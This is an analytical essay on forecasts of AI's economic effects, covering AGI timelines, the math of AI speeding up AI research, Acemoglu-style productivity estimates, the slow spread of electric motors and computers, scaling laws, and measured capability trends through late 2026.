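The argument assumes that some achievable amount of effective compute is enough for AGI. If AGI also needs a new idea, its date depends on when someone has that idea, and growth in compute helps only by allowing more experiments. Todd, a careful advocate of the argument, accepted this but still thought the odds were good, because a new method about as important as reasoning training had turned up every year or two. He put the chance of AI with transformative effects by around 2030 at roughly 50%, which leaves a large chance of an ordinary slowdown, and said his estimate varied between 30% and 80% depending on the day.

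### The forecasts on record

Dario Amodei has made the most directly economic forecast, suggesting that powerful AI could bring sustained growth of 10 to 20% a year. At 20%, an economy doubles in under four years. He defines powerful AI as systems that outperform leading experts in most fields and can run in very many copies. In August 2025 his fellow Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark thought such a system was on track to be buildable by the end of 2026 and to run in many copies in 2027. In May 2026 Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without human help would exist by the end of 2028.

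OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company announced that it had reached an earlier goal, an "automated research intern" that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. According to Help Net Security, people also had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

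The AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder". Its definition includes cost, so a system that could do the coding only at enormous expense wouldn't qualify, and a cheap enough one might follow years later. In their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimate that time horizons double every 4 to 4.5 months. Starting from 16 hours in spring 2026, they would reach a full working month by about the middle of 2027 at that pace. However, METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

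Outside forecasters have been more doubtful. In August 2025 METR published a survey on whether the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments) gave it 8%. Their answers predate most of the evidence below.

Many of the boldest forecasters would profit if investors believed them. Anthropic and OpenAI sell AI models and raise money based on what later models might do. Aschenbrenner launched an investment fund for AGI alongside his essays, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. The business professor Ethan Mollick, quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*, saw "some marketing" in Anthropic's writing on the subject, along with "a lot of very sincere beliefs". Matthew Barnett also has a reason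 to be optimistic, since he co-founded a company that aims to automate work, but he thought that shortages of data and compute stood in the way.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The most ambitious forecasts rely on a feedback loop in which AI helps with the research that improves AI. Some people in the field call any such help recursive self-improvement, while others reserve the term for AI that does all the work itself. Aschenbrenner thinks millions of automated researchers could fit ten years of progress in AI methods into one year or less. If so, developers would only have to build AI that is good at AI research before 2030, and that AI could then deal with the remaining obstacles.

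Anthropic has published the most evidence that the loop, in which AI helps build better AI, is getting stronger. The company reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to judge who had led it. *When AI builds itself* (2026) compares Claude's decisions in AI research with those of Anthropic's human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, against 50% for Anthropic's models from 2025. Anthropic's engineers were also merging about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024, although lines of code are easy to produce and are a poor measure of the research's value. Anthropic thinks AI cannot yet design its successor alone and may never do so.

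Cunningham and his co-authors, nine economists in all, ask how strong the loop would have to be to keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips. In simplified form, their condition is

$$r \times e \times c > 1$$

where $r$ is the percentage gain in efficiency from 1% more research effort, $e$ is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and $c$ is the number of points that come from better efficiency, measured on a logarithmic scale.

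Efficiency has roughly tripled each year while research inputs also tripled, so they set $r$ at 1. They estimate $c$ at 6.5, which means that tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to the index. The next tripling of efficiency takes three times the research effort, so for the loop to keep going unaided, those 7 points would have to triple research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point.

To estimate the actual figure, they compare two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to 9% per point, compounded. Reaching 15% per point would have required about a tenfold gain.

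Even 9% is probably too high. People tend to overrate how much a tool helps them, and technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Doubling productivity over 16 points works out to about 4% a point. Engineers' work is also only one part of research, which needs a lot of compute for experiments too. But the help per point seems to be rising. The share of OpenAI's research compute used to run its own coding models grew a hundredfold in the six months to July 2026.

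The 15% threshold is no more certain than the 9% figure. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, the top estimate in the earlier table, and research inputs still only triple, $r$ is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%. The loop would then already be sustaining itself, if the staff's estimate of the help they get is right. If efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year, the threshold rises to about 18%. Two of the economists, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, describe the calibration as "very loose" in a note for METR (2026), and think nobody can rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

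A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. On the central figures, the product of the three terms is about 0.6. An improvement from outside the loop then leads to a further gain 0.6 times as large, then another 0.36 times as large as the original, and so on. These shrinking gains bring the total to about two and a half times the original improvement. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly describes the loop with a number like the reproduction number of an epidemic. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones. The number can exceed 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate, and progress can be fast for other reasons while the number is below 1.

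The overall pace of progress is therefore weak evidence for or against the loop, but so far it doesn't suggest a dramatic change. Anthropic has not found a sustained doubling of its own pace, even as Claude's share of the work has risen. The technology writer Ramez Naam objects in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026) that OpenAI's models have made no clear progress on the company's real research tasks. Both observations are consistent with AI taking over much of the labour while something else limits the speed, such as the supply of compute for experiments or human judgement about what to try.

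Faster AI research also would not automatically make the economy larger. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI is best at problems where success can be tested quickly and easily, such as making a piece of code run faster, and some of those problems have limited room for improvement. A program that already uses 50% of its chips' capacity, for example, can be made at most twice as fast. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) questions the common inference that AI will become superhuman in every field soon after AI research is automated, because companies now concentrate on coding and AI research. A model could become very good at improving the training of other models while remaining mediocre at law and management. It might also discover how to learn a new job from a few examples, as people do, in which case the gains would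 reach the rest of the economy much sooner.

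## The case that the gains will be small or slow to arrive

Many economists accept that AI models will keep improving but still expect little change in growth. Some argue that AI will make only a small share of a country's work cheaper, and only somewhat cheaper, so the total gain will be small. Others think the eventual gain could be large but that firms will need decades to rearrange their work around AI. If AI doubled output over fifty years, for example, it would add only about 1.4 percentage points a year to growth.

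### Acemoglu's estimate

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) contains the best-known calculation that finds a small effect. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, first circulated the paper in April 2024. He multiplies four numbers to get the gain in total factor productivity (TFP) over ten years.

Acemoglu starts with task exposure, the share of work tasks that AI could do or speed up. A 2023 study of language models put this at about 20%, weighting each task by its share of GDP. He expects firms to find it profitable to automate only 23% of these exposed tasks within ten years, which comes to 4.6% of all tasks.

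For the saving on each task, he averages two experiments, which found gains of 14% for customer-service staff and 40% for professionals doing writing tasks. The average is 27%, which he treats as a saving in labour costs. Labour makes up only about 57% of the cost of these tasks and equipment makes up the rest, so the total cost falls by about 15%. Altogether:

$$0.20 \times 0.23 \times 0.27 \times 0.57 \approx 0.007$$

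AI therefore raises TFP by about 0.7% over the whole decade, or 0.07 percentage points a year. In an economy the size of America's, that is worth roughly $200 billion a year by the end of the decade, but it is far too small to notice in the growth figures.

Different drafts give slightly different totals. The April 2024 draft has 0.71%, which matches a labour share of 57%. A labour share of 53.5% produces 0.66%, the total in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online comparison from the MIT Stone Center, which Acemoglu co-directs. Acemoglu also thinks the true figure could be below 0.53%, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) gives transcribing audio as an easy task, and diagnosing a cough or hiring the right candidate as hard ones. The right answer to the hard tasks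 depends on a lot of context, and it may take a long time to find out whether a choice was good. Todd had the same worry about training models on work that nobody can quickly check.

### Why he can multiply

Acemoglu's multiplication relies on Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. In a competitive economy, for small changes,

$$\Delta \ln \text{TFP} \approx \sum_i s_i \, \Delta \ln a_i$$

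where $s_i$ is the share of all costs that goes on task $i$, and $a_i$ is productivity in that task. Suppose an economy spends $100 in total, of which $4.60 goes on the tasks that firms hand to AI. If AI makes those tasks 15% cheaper, it frees 69 cents' worth of labour and equipment, enough to produce about 0.7% more of everything.

The theorem assumes that labour and equipment are already in their best uses, so an extra dollar's worth of labour adds about a dollar's worth of output wherever it goes. To a first approximation, the gain in output therefore doesn't depend on which jobs the freed workers move to.

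The theorem has an unwelcome implication for anyone impressed by a particular AI system. A program that did all existing translation for free could save the economy no more than it now spends on translation, however good the program was. (People would also find new uses for free translation, but the formula doesn't count them.)

Large cost reductions change each task's share of total costs. If a task makes up 5% of costs and has to be combined with other tasks in fixed proportions, and AI makes it ten times cheaper, its share falls to about 0.5%. Another tenfold improvement would then save almost nothing, because the other tasks are the bottleneck.

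### The same formula with other inputs

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, use Acemoglu's formula and get an answer ten times as large. They assume that 60% of tasks are exposed, that using AI will be profitable for half of those, and that it saves 40% of labour costs:

$$0.60 \times 0.50 \times 0.40 \times 0.57 \approx 0.068$$

Aghion and Bunel estimate that AI could raise productivity by 6.8% in a decade, or about 0.68 percentage points a year. Their figure for the share of tasks exposed to AI is 3 times Acemoglu's, their adoption rate is 2.2 times his, and their cost saving is 1.5 times his. These three differences account for nearly all of the gap between the two estimates, though none looks outlandish by itself. With the lowest inputs Aghion and Bunel consider reasonable, the gain is 0.07 points a year, and with the highest it is 1.24.

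Aghion and Bunel have the better argument on adoption. Acemoglu's 23% comes from a study of computer vision (AI that interprets images). It is the share of tasks for which American firms would have found the technology worth its cost at the time. Using it for a ten-year forecast amounts to assuming that AI gets no cheaper. Aghion and Bunel let computing costs fall by 22% a year, in line with one estimate of the recent trend, and the share implied by the same study rises to about 50%.

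Their exposure figure is harder to defend. It comes from research that looked at the abilities each job requires instead of the tasks people do, and they assume that 60% of tasks make up about 60% of GDP. A measure this broad probably includes a lot of work that AI helps with only slightly. But they take an average saving of 40% from studies of programming, writing and customer service, where AI is unusually useful, and apply it to all of this work. Each input is plausible, but they probably shouldn't be combined.

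Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, put much larger numbers into a similar framework. It is a working paper from an institute at Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in the subject, though it attaches no probabilities to its three scenarios. The MIT Stone Center sets the inputs side by side:

| | Exposed tasks | Share of these done with AI | Saving per task | Labour share | TFP gain | Points a year |
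|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 53.5% | 0.66% in 10 years | 0.07 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 6.8% in 10 years | 0.68 |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 20% | 20% | 0.30 | 60% | 0.7% in 6 years | 0.12 |
| Substantial | 30% | 40% | 0.45 | 60% | 3.1% in 6 years | 0.51 |
| Extreme | 50% | 60% | 0.80 | 60% | 13.4% in 6 years | 2.10 |

The savings in the last three rows are falls in the logarithm of cost, so 0.30 means the task becomes 26% cheaper and 0.80 means 55% cheaper.

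### Other forecasts of the same kind

Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, summarises several more estimates. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, puts the gain in productivity and GDP at only 1.5% by 2035, rising to almost 3% in 2055 and 3.7% in 2075. It counts about 40% of GDP as exposed, twice Acemoglu's figure, but also uses his 23% for profitable adoption. The boost to growth peaks at 0.2 points in 2032 and then fades as firms finish adopting, so this is almost entirely a level effect. (Korinek and colleagues list Penn Wharton among the larger forecasts, but 1.5% by 2035 is much closer to Acemoglu's.)

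Economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, model each industry separately. Cheaper legal or software services lower costs for the firms that buy them, so a gain in one industry spreads to others. The Baumol effect works against this, because industries with slow productivity growth take up a rising share of spending as other things get cheaper. If AI transforms software and barely touches nursing, work like nursing will make up more of the economy. In 2024, the OECD economists estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth in the United States. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) uses 65 American industries and raises the upper end to 0.9 points.

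The results also depend on what a country produces. SUERF's *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies* reports 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points of extra labour productivity growth a year in countries such as the United States and Britain, which have large finance and technology industries and adopt AI faster. The range for countries such as Italy and Japan is 0.2 to 0.8.

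In 2023 Goldman Sachs published one of the more optimistic estimates, that generative AI would add about 1.5 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth for ten years. But the ten years begin only once businesses have widely adopted AI. In the earlier cases Goldman studied, productivity booms began about twenty years after the breakthrough, when roughly half of businesses were using the technology. Goldman could therefore be right about the size of the gain even if AI adds almost nothing to productivity growth before 2030.

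These figures are hard to compare because some measure TFP and others labour productivity. When TFP rises, firms also find it worthwhile to invest in more equipment. If capital per hour eventually grows as fast as output per hour, the growth equation for labour productivity becomes

$$g_{Y/H} = \frac{g_A}{1-\alpha}$$

and with $\alpha$ at one third, every point of TFP growth adds 1.5 points to labour productivity growth. On that basis:

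| Estimate | Extra labour productivity growth, points a year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.1 (converted) | 10 years |
| Penn Wharton | 0.15 | To 2035 |
| OECD, 2024 | 0.4 to 0.9 | 10 years |
| Aghion and Bunel | 1.0 (converted) | 10 years |
| Filippucci and colleagues | Up to 1.4 (converted) | 10 years |
| Goldman Sachs | About 1.5 | 10 years after widespread adoption |

Most forecasts other than Acemoglu's and Penn Wharton's are therefore within a factor of about four of each other. The median respondent in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, expects GDP to grow by 2.5% a year, about half a percentage point above the usual medium-run forecast. Even if Goldman's figure is right, American growth would stay below 4%.

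### How far the formula can stretch

It's worth checking how much the answer depends on Acemoglu's caution. Suppose that 50% of tasks are exposed and firms use AI for 60% of them, with the same 15% saving in total cost. The gain is

$$0.50 \times 0.60 \times 0.15 = 0.045$$

or 4.5% in a decade, more than six times his estimate but still under half a point a year. If AI could help with every task in the economy, and firms used it for all of them, the gain would be about 15%. Spread over ten years, this adds 1.4 points a year. Growth of 30% a year would make the economy almost fourteen times larger over the same period, so no amount of arguing about exposure and adoption can close the gap.

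Larger savings increase the estimated gain, but AI can't save more than 100% of the cost of labour. The formula's maximum gain is 57%, which assumes that AI does all human work for free. That figure is unreliable because such a large change is far outside the range in which Hulten's theorem holds, and because machines that can do all the work can also build more machines. Economists need a different model to estimate the effects of that much automation.

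A gain of ordinary size can briefly produce very fast growth if it arrives quickly. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI adds only 13.4% to total factor productivity by 2030. Firms also invest heavily in the machines that do the automated work, which brings the gain in GDP to 32%. Almost all of the GDP gain comes after 2027, so GDP growth reaches 15% a year in 2030. Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) describes this as more than seven times the current pace. The same gains would be much harder to notice if they were spread over thirty years.

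### What the formula leaves out

The savings in Acemoglu's estimate come from experiments with early AI assistants, and current models are far more capable. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) tries to correct for this by projecting how much models will improve over the next several years. Based on experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers, it projects an average productivity gain of 175% per task. Applying that gain to 19.9% of tasks and multiplying by a labour share of 57% gives an overall productivity gain of about 20% over a decade.

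I think this figure is much too high. It leaves out the adoption step, so it assumes that firms will use AI for every exposed task. It also treats a productivity gain as a cost saving. Someone who becomes 175% more productive produces 2.75 times as much, which lowers the labour cost per unit by 64%. (The two measures are close for small gains, so the problem hardly matters at 27%.) Using 64% instead of 175% reduces the total to about 7%, and applying Acemoglu's 23% adoption rate reduces it to 1.7%. Better models raise the estimate considerably, but it remains small.

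A subtler problem is that savings grow over time. The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti point out that a firm switches from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same, so it gains nothing at first. It gains later because machines improve faster than people do. They estimate that this difference has been at least 3 percentage points a year. At that rate, a task becomes about 26% cheaper relative to human labour within ten years of the switch, and 45% cheaper within twenty. If AI improves much faster than older machines did, a saving measured once in an experiment will leave out most of the eventual benefit.

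*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critical essay, goes through the channels by which AI could raise productivity in Acemoglu's model. His estimate covers AI that takes over tasks people do now or helps people do them. It leaves out further improvement in tasks that machines already do, as well as entirely new tasks and products. Leaving out new tasks and products is a serious omission for a long forecast, since much of what people gained from electricity and computers came from things that had not existed before. It is harder to say how much the omission matters over ten years.

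Faster research may be the largest omission. Aghion and Bunel note that AI could permanently raise growth by helping people find new ideas, but their estimate excludes this. Korinek and colleagues do include it and were surprised by how little it added. Even in their extreme scenario, faster research raises labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030, because research still depends on physical work such as running experiments. They regard this as a lower bound because their model omits some of the ways research and automation could reinforce each other.

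AI's effect on productivity can also be estimated from how much firms invest in software, research and other intangible assets, rather than by adding up tasks. MS2Discovery's *Distinguished visiting speaker AI as an innovation*, an announcement of a lecture by the economist Jonathan Haskel, describes one such estimate, in which AI eventually raises annual labour productivity growth by up to 1 percentage point in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe. This is some reassurance that the moderate forecasts don't depend entirely on Acemoglu's method.

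The omissions limit the formula's scope but don't refute it. It works well for estimating how much richer a country gets if AI makes its existing work cheaper by a given amount, and it helps identify forecasts that mistake an impressive demonstration for a large economic gain. But Acemoglu presented 0.7% as an upper limit, and the calculation can't support that because two of its inputs are based on the AI of 2023 and a third on what image recognition used to cost.

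### Motors and computers

The economist Robin Hanson argues that AI will spread slowly because it is a general-purpose technology, like steam power or electricity, and such technologies have always taken decades to change the economy. He isn't persuaded that AI is different because it can replace human brains, since people said the same during earlier waves of excitement about automation. He thinks transformative AI will probably come eventually, but he expects unemployment and growth to stay near their usual ranges for the rest of this decade.

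Electric motors are the standard example of a technology whose gains were slow to arrive. A factory in the late 19th century had one large steam engine, which turned a long shaft running through the building, and belts connected each machine to the shaft. When owners first bought electric motors, many replaced the steam engine with one big motor and kept the shaft. This saved some fuel but left the work unchanged, because machines still had to stand where the shaft could reach them.

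The larger gains came when motors became small enough for each machine to have its own. Aghion and Bunel, who take this history from the economic historian Paul David, date the change to the 1910s. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, which made the assembly line possible. But this often required a new building, and few owners wanted to tear down a factory that still made money. In 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power driving American factory machinery, and they didn't reach half until about 1920.

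Computers followed a similar pattern. The first microprocessor went on sale in 1971, but American labour productivity grew by only 1.4% a year from 1984 to 1995. Growth then rose to 2.2% from 1996 to 2007 and fell back to 1.0% over the next decade. As before, part of the delay arose because firms that put a computer on every desk but kept their old procedures gained little.

Aghion and Bunel also forecast AI's effect from past booms. Labour productivity growth rose by 0.8 percentage points in the American computer boom and by 1.3 points when electricity spread through Europe in the 1920s, so they expect AI to add something in that range. The estimate is generous because it attributes the whole acceleration to the technologies. Part of Europe's growth in the 1920s may have been recovery from the First World War, even though they exclude the years from 1914 to 1920. Both booms also ended, and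 one explanation they give for the end of the computer boom is that a few very large firms came to dominate whole industries and discouraged new competitors. Some of those firms have been dominant in AI from the start.

History is a poor guide to when the gains will arrive, however, because it isn't clear when to start counting. Aghion and Bunel count from the 1990s, when machine learning became important, so a thirty-year delay would put the gains at about now. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 would put them in the early 2050s. AI Frontiers puts the delay at 40 years for electrification and 20 for computerisation. Even a 20-year delay, counted from ChatGPT's release, would put the gains in 2042, several model generations from now.

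### Why better models might not speed things up

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, developed the diffusion argument for AI in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They use "normal" to include important technologies such as electricity. They distinguish between inventing better AI methods, building useful products, and the slower process in which people and organisations adopt those products and change how they work. Faster progress in AI methods doesn't automatically speed up adoption.

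Their argument is strongest where mistakes can do serious harm. The American software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but it missed about two thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it at a hospital. After experiences like this, a sensible hospital tests a new system on its own patients before relying on it. A better model may pass the test more easily, but the hospital still has to wait for the results.

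Rules add further delay. According to AI Frontiers, a program that reads medical scans well still faces medical device regulation, malpractice liability, insurers' payment codes and state licensing boards. Economists at the International Monetary Fund, whose work Cunningham also summarises, estimate that Europe's productivity gains would fall by more than 30% if regulation halved AI exposure in the affected tasks and sectors. That is a large loss, but it suggests that most of the gain would survive even fairly heavy regulation.

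### Whether AI can help install itself

AI needs much less new equipment than electricity did. Factories had to wait for power stations, wiring and often new buildings, while AI reaches offices through the computers and internet connections they already have, so it will very likely spread faster than electric motors did. Having the equipment is weaker evidence that firms will reorganise quickly, since the offices that gained little from computers in the 1980s had them too.

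Another reply is that AI, unlike the electric motor, can do some of its own installation. AI Frontiers suggests that it could automate compliance work and speed up regulatory approval. It can also write the code that connects a new system to an old database, or work out from a firm's records how a process actually runs. Aschenbrenner's drop-in remote worker is the extreme version of this idea. Hanson thinks AI is nowhere near able to reorganise firms. He has some support from the experience of OpenAI, which knows the technology as well as anyone and whose own research agents still often need people to step in.

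I expect AI to remove some of these delays and leave others almost untouched. It can probably make software and paperwork much cheaper, but it can't accept legal liability or shorten a trial that has to follow patients for a year. Managers will also still have reasons to resist a reorganisation that would eliminate their own jobs, however capable the model is. If this is right, AI will spread quickly in software and slowly in hospitals and schools, which employ far more people. AI Frontiers proposes a similar test, which is to watch whether adoption speeds up outside technology and finance.

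The history of motors may also be a poor guide to later model generations. A factory that had installed one big motor had to start again to benefit from small ones, but a firm that has connected a model to its files, trained its staff and agreed on who checks the output can often switch to a better model by changing a setting. The first installation might take ten years and the next improvement a few weeks. The early figures would then look like slow diffusion, but once enough firms had done the groundwork, growth could pick up faster than it did with electricity.

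AI could come into wide use, but the fastest forecasts depend on this happening very soon. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, people use AI for 60% of the work it can help with by 2030, about eight years after ChatGPT's release. After well over a decade on sale, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of factory power, and they took about another twenty years to reach half.

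## Does more computing power keep producing more capable models?

Slow adoption could limit the gains from even an excellent model, and the forecast of a drop-in remote worker by about 2030 depends on models continuing to improve at roughly their recent pace. Until about 2024, developers got much of that improvement by training larger models on more text. They have since found other uses for computing power, with different costs and limits.

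### Scaling laws

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained many small and medium-sized models and measured how badly each one predicted the next token, which is called its loss. The loss fell smoothly as they added parameters, text or compute. It followed a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute reduced the loss by about the same percentage. They concluded that a developer with more compute should use most of it for a larger model and relatively little for more text.

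Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected that advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models and found that size and text should grow in roughly equal proportion. They fitted this formula:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^a} + \frac{B}{D^b}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable (nobody can know what a novelist will call the next character). The other two terms make up the reducible error. $A/N^a$ shrinks as the model grows, and $B/D^b$ shrinks with more training tokens. The constants $A$ and $B$ set the size of these terms, and the exponents $a$ and $b$ set how quickly they shrink. Hoffmann and colleagues published $E = 1.69$, $A = 406$, $B = 411$, $a = 0.34$ and $b = 0.28$.

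DeepMind tested the advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. An older DeepMind model, Gopher, took about as much compute to train but had four times as many parameters and was trained on only 300 billion tokens. The formula gives a reducible error of 0.25 for Chinchilla and 0.30 for Gopher, and Chinchilla did better on most tests. Epoch AI now puts Chinchilla at 111 on its Capabilities Index (ECI) and Gopher at 104, although the uncertainty intervals overlap a lot.

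The formula also gives the return on extra compute. Training takes about $6ND$ operations, and if a developer always chooses the best $N$ and $D$ for its compute $C$, then

$$\text{reducible error} \propto C^{-ab/(a+b)} = C^{-0.154}$$

Ten times the compute cuts the reducible error by 30% ($10^{-0.154} = 0.70$). A hundred times the compute cuts it by 51%, and roughly halving it again takes another hundredfold increase. In 2024, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues re-estimated the formula from data they recovered from one of the paper's charts, and got exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37. With those exponents, ten times the compute cuts the reducible error by 34% and a hundred times cuts it by 56%. These returns are a bit better, but they still diminish quickly.

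It's hard to tell from these numbers what a better model could do. Starting from Chinchilla, a hundredfold increase in compute lowers the total loss from about 1.94 to 1.81, which means the typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token rises from 14% to 16%. This is an average over an enormous amount of text. Most tokens are either easy for any model or unpredictable for every model, and a comma counts as much as the token that completes a proof. A small change in the average can therefore include a large change in some skill, such as the arithmetic that only the largest versions of GPT-3 could do. The loss also measures how well a model predicts existing text, which is quite different from working towards a goal for a day without going wrong.

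### From larger models to longer thinking

Epoch's scores show why developers changed course. GPT-4o scored between 128 and 130, depending on the version. GPT-4.5, a much larger model, scored 137 in February 2025. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, had already scored 142 two months earlier, and OpenAI apparently built it on GPT-4o without a new, larger round of pre-training. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) likewise attributes most of that year's gains on difficult tests to new techniques rather than larger training runs.

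The new approach uses compute for reinforcement learning, the training on checkable problems that produced the reasoning models. It also uses more compute for inference whenever a model reasons at length before answering. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord tried to separate the effects of the two using OpenAI's published results. He estimates that increasing inference compute 100-fold improves performance as much as increasing reinforcement learning compute 10,000-fold.

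If Ord is right, developers have already had the cheap gains. By his ratio, increasing spending on reinforcement learning a thousandfold, from R1's $1 million to $1 billion, improves a model about as much as letting it do 32 times more thinking ($\sqrt{1000}$). The next thousandfold increase would cost $1 trillion. Ord therefore expects most further gains from this approach to come from longer chains of reasoning.

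A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over every user, but it pays for longer reasoning on every task. If a $1 billion training run produces a model that does 10 billion tasks, training adds 10 cents to each. But if the model has to reason a hundred times longer, a task that cost 10 cents to run costs $10 every time. ARC Prize, which runs a benchmark of visual puzzles, first estimated that OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, cost $20 per puzzle at its cheaper setting, and later raised the estimate to $200 (Ord, 2025). Ord also suspects, according to *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, that the cost of running AI agents is growing faster than the length of the tasks they can do.

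In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI replies that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast. A summary in gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) puts the fall at five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, a puzzle that costs $200 to solve would cost between $2 and $8 two years later. Epoch also thinks Ord's 10,000-fold estimate rests on too little data. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axis of the charts he used, and newer reinforcement learning methods are more efficient.

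Epoch's objection to the 10,000-fold figure seems fair, but its point about falling costs doesn't contradict Ord. He is concerned with what each advance costs when it first arrives, while Epoch is describing how that cost falls afterwards. If the first AI that can do some job cost ten times as much as the person who does it now, no firm would replace anyone with it. But if the cost then fell fivefold a year, the AI would match the person's wage in about 17 months. That adds a delay to the forecasts of an AI remote worker, but it is short compared with the decades factories took to adopt electric motors.

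Extra spending also helps only if the model can make use of it, and in one test by METR, larger budgets soon stopped helping. The test used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR estimates that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% improvement, though it considers the figure very uncertain. METR let six AI models spend up to $10,000 each, and the two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, improved the record by about 1% and 1.5%. METR estimates that above a budget of between $0 and $3,300, depending on the model, a person would achieve more for the same money. Easy improvements were scarce because contestants had already made the training more than 30 times faster, and newer models may do better.

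### The trend to late 2026

Measured capability has kept rising during this change of method. METR revised its tasks more than once over the period below, so its early and late time horizons are only roughly comparable.

| Model | Released | ECI score (interval) | Time horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 (115–133) | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142 (140–144) | 40 minutes |
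| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 (fixed) | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150 (147–153) | 4.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | | 12 hours (5–66) |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | About a working week |

Epoch AI finds that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen about 90% faster since April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year instead of 8. The faster pace has continued since August 2025, with OpenAI's internal version of the index rising 16.4 points a year, according to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The slower pace before 2024 is harder to pin down because the uncertainty interval for GPT-4's score is 18 points wide. Epoch's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a speed-up on three of four measures, mostly in programming and mathematics. Epoch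 cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose answers are harder to check.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* explains a deeper problem with any claim about acceleration. Nobody has a unit of capability that stays the same size all along the scale, as a degree Celsius does. A test can show fairly reliably that one model is better than another, but not how much better. Time horizons at least use a familiar unit, although going from one minute to two may be a very different achievement from going from one week to two.

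A more practical problem with ordinary benchmarks is that models eventually answer nearly every question correctly. FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that take experts hours or days. The best score on it rose from about 10% to 25% during 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. By September 2026 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier, which leaves almost no room to measure further progress. In June 2026, Epoch, which runs the test, also corrected errors affecting 42% of the problems. Errors like these can make a model seem to have stopped improving, because its score can't rise further if the benchmark's answers to the remaining problems are wrong.

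### What a time horizon leaves out

To find a model's time horizon, METR fits a curve for how success falls as tasks get longer. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$ is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

where $h$ is the 50% time horizon and $k$ sets how steeply success falls. For Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and only 27 minutes at 80%, about the same as older models. Those two figures imply that $k$ is about 0.58. On the same curve, the model would succeed 95% of the time only on tasks of about two minutes.

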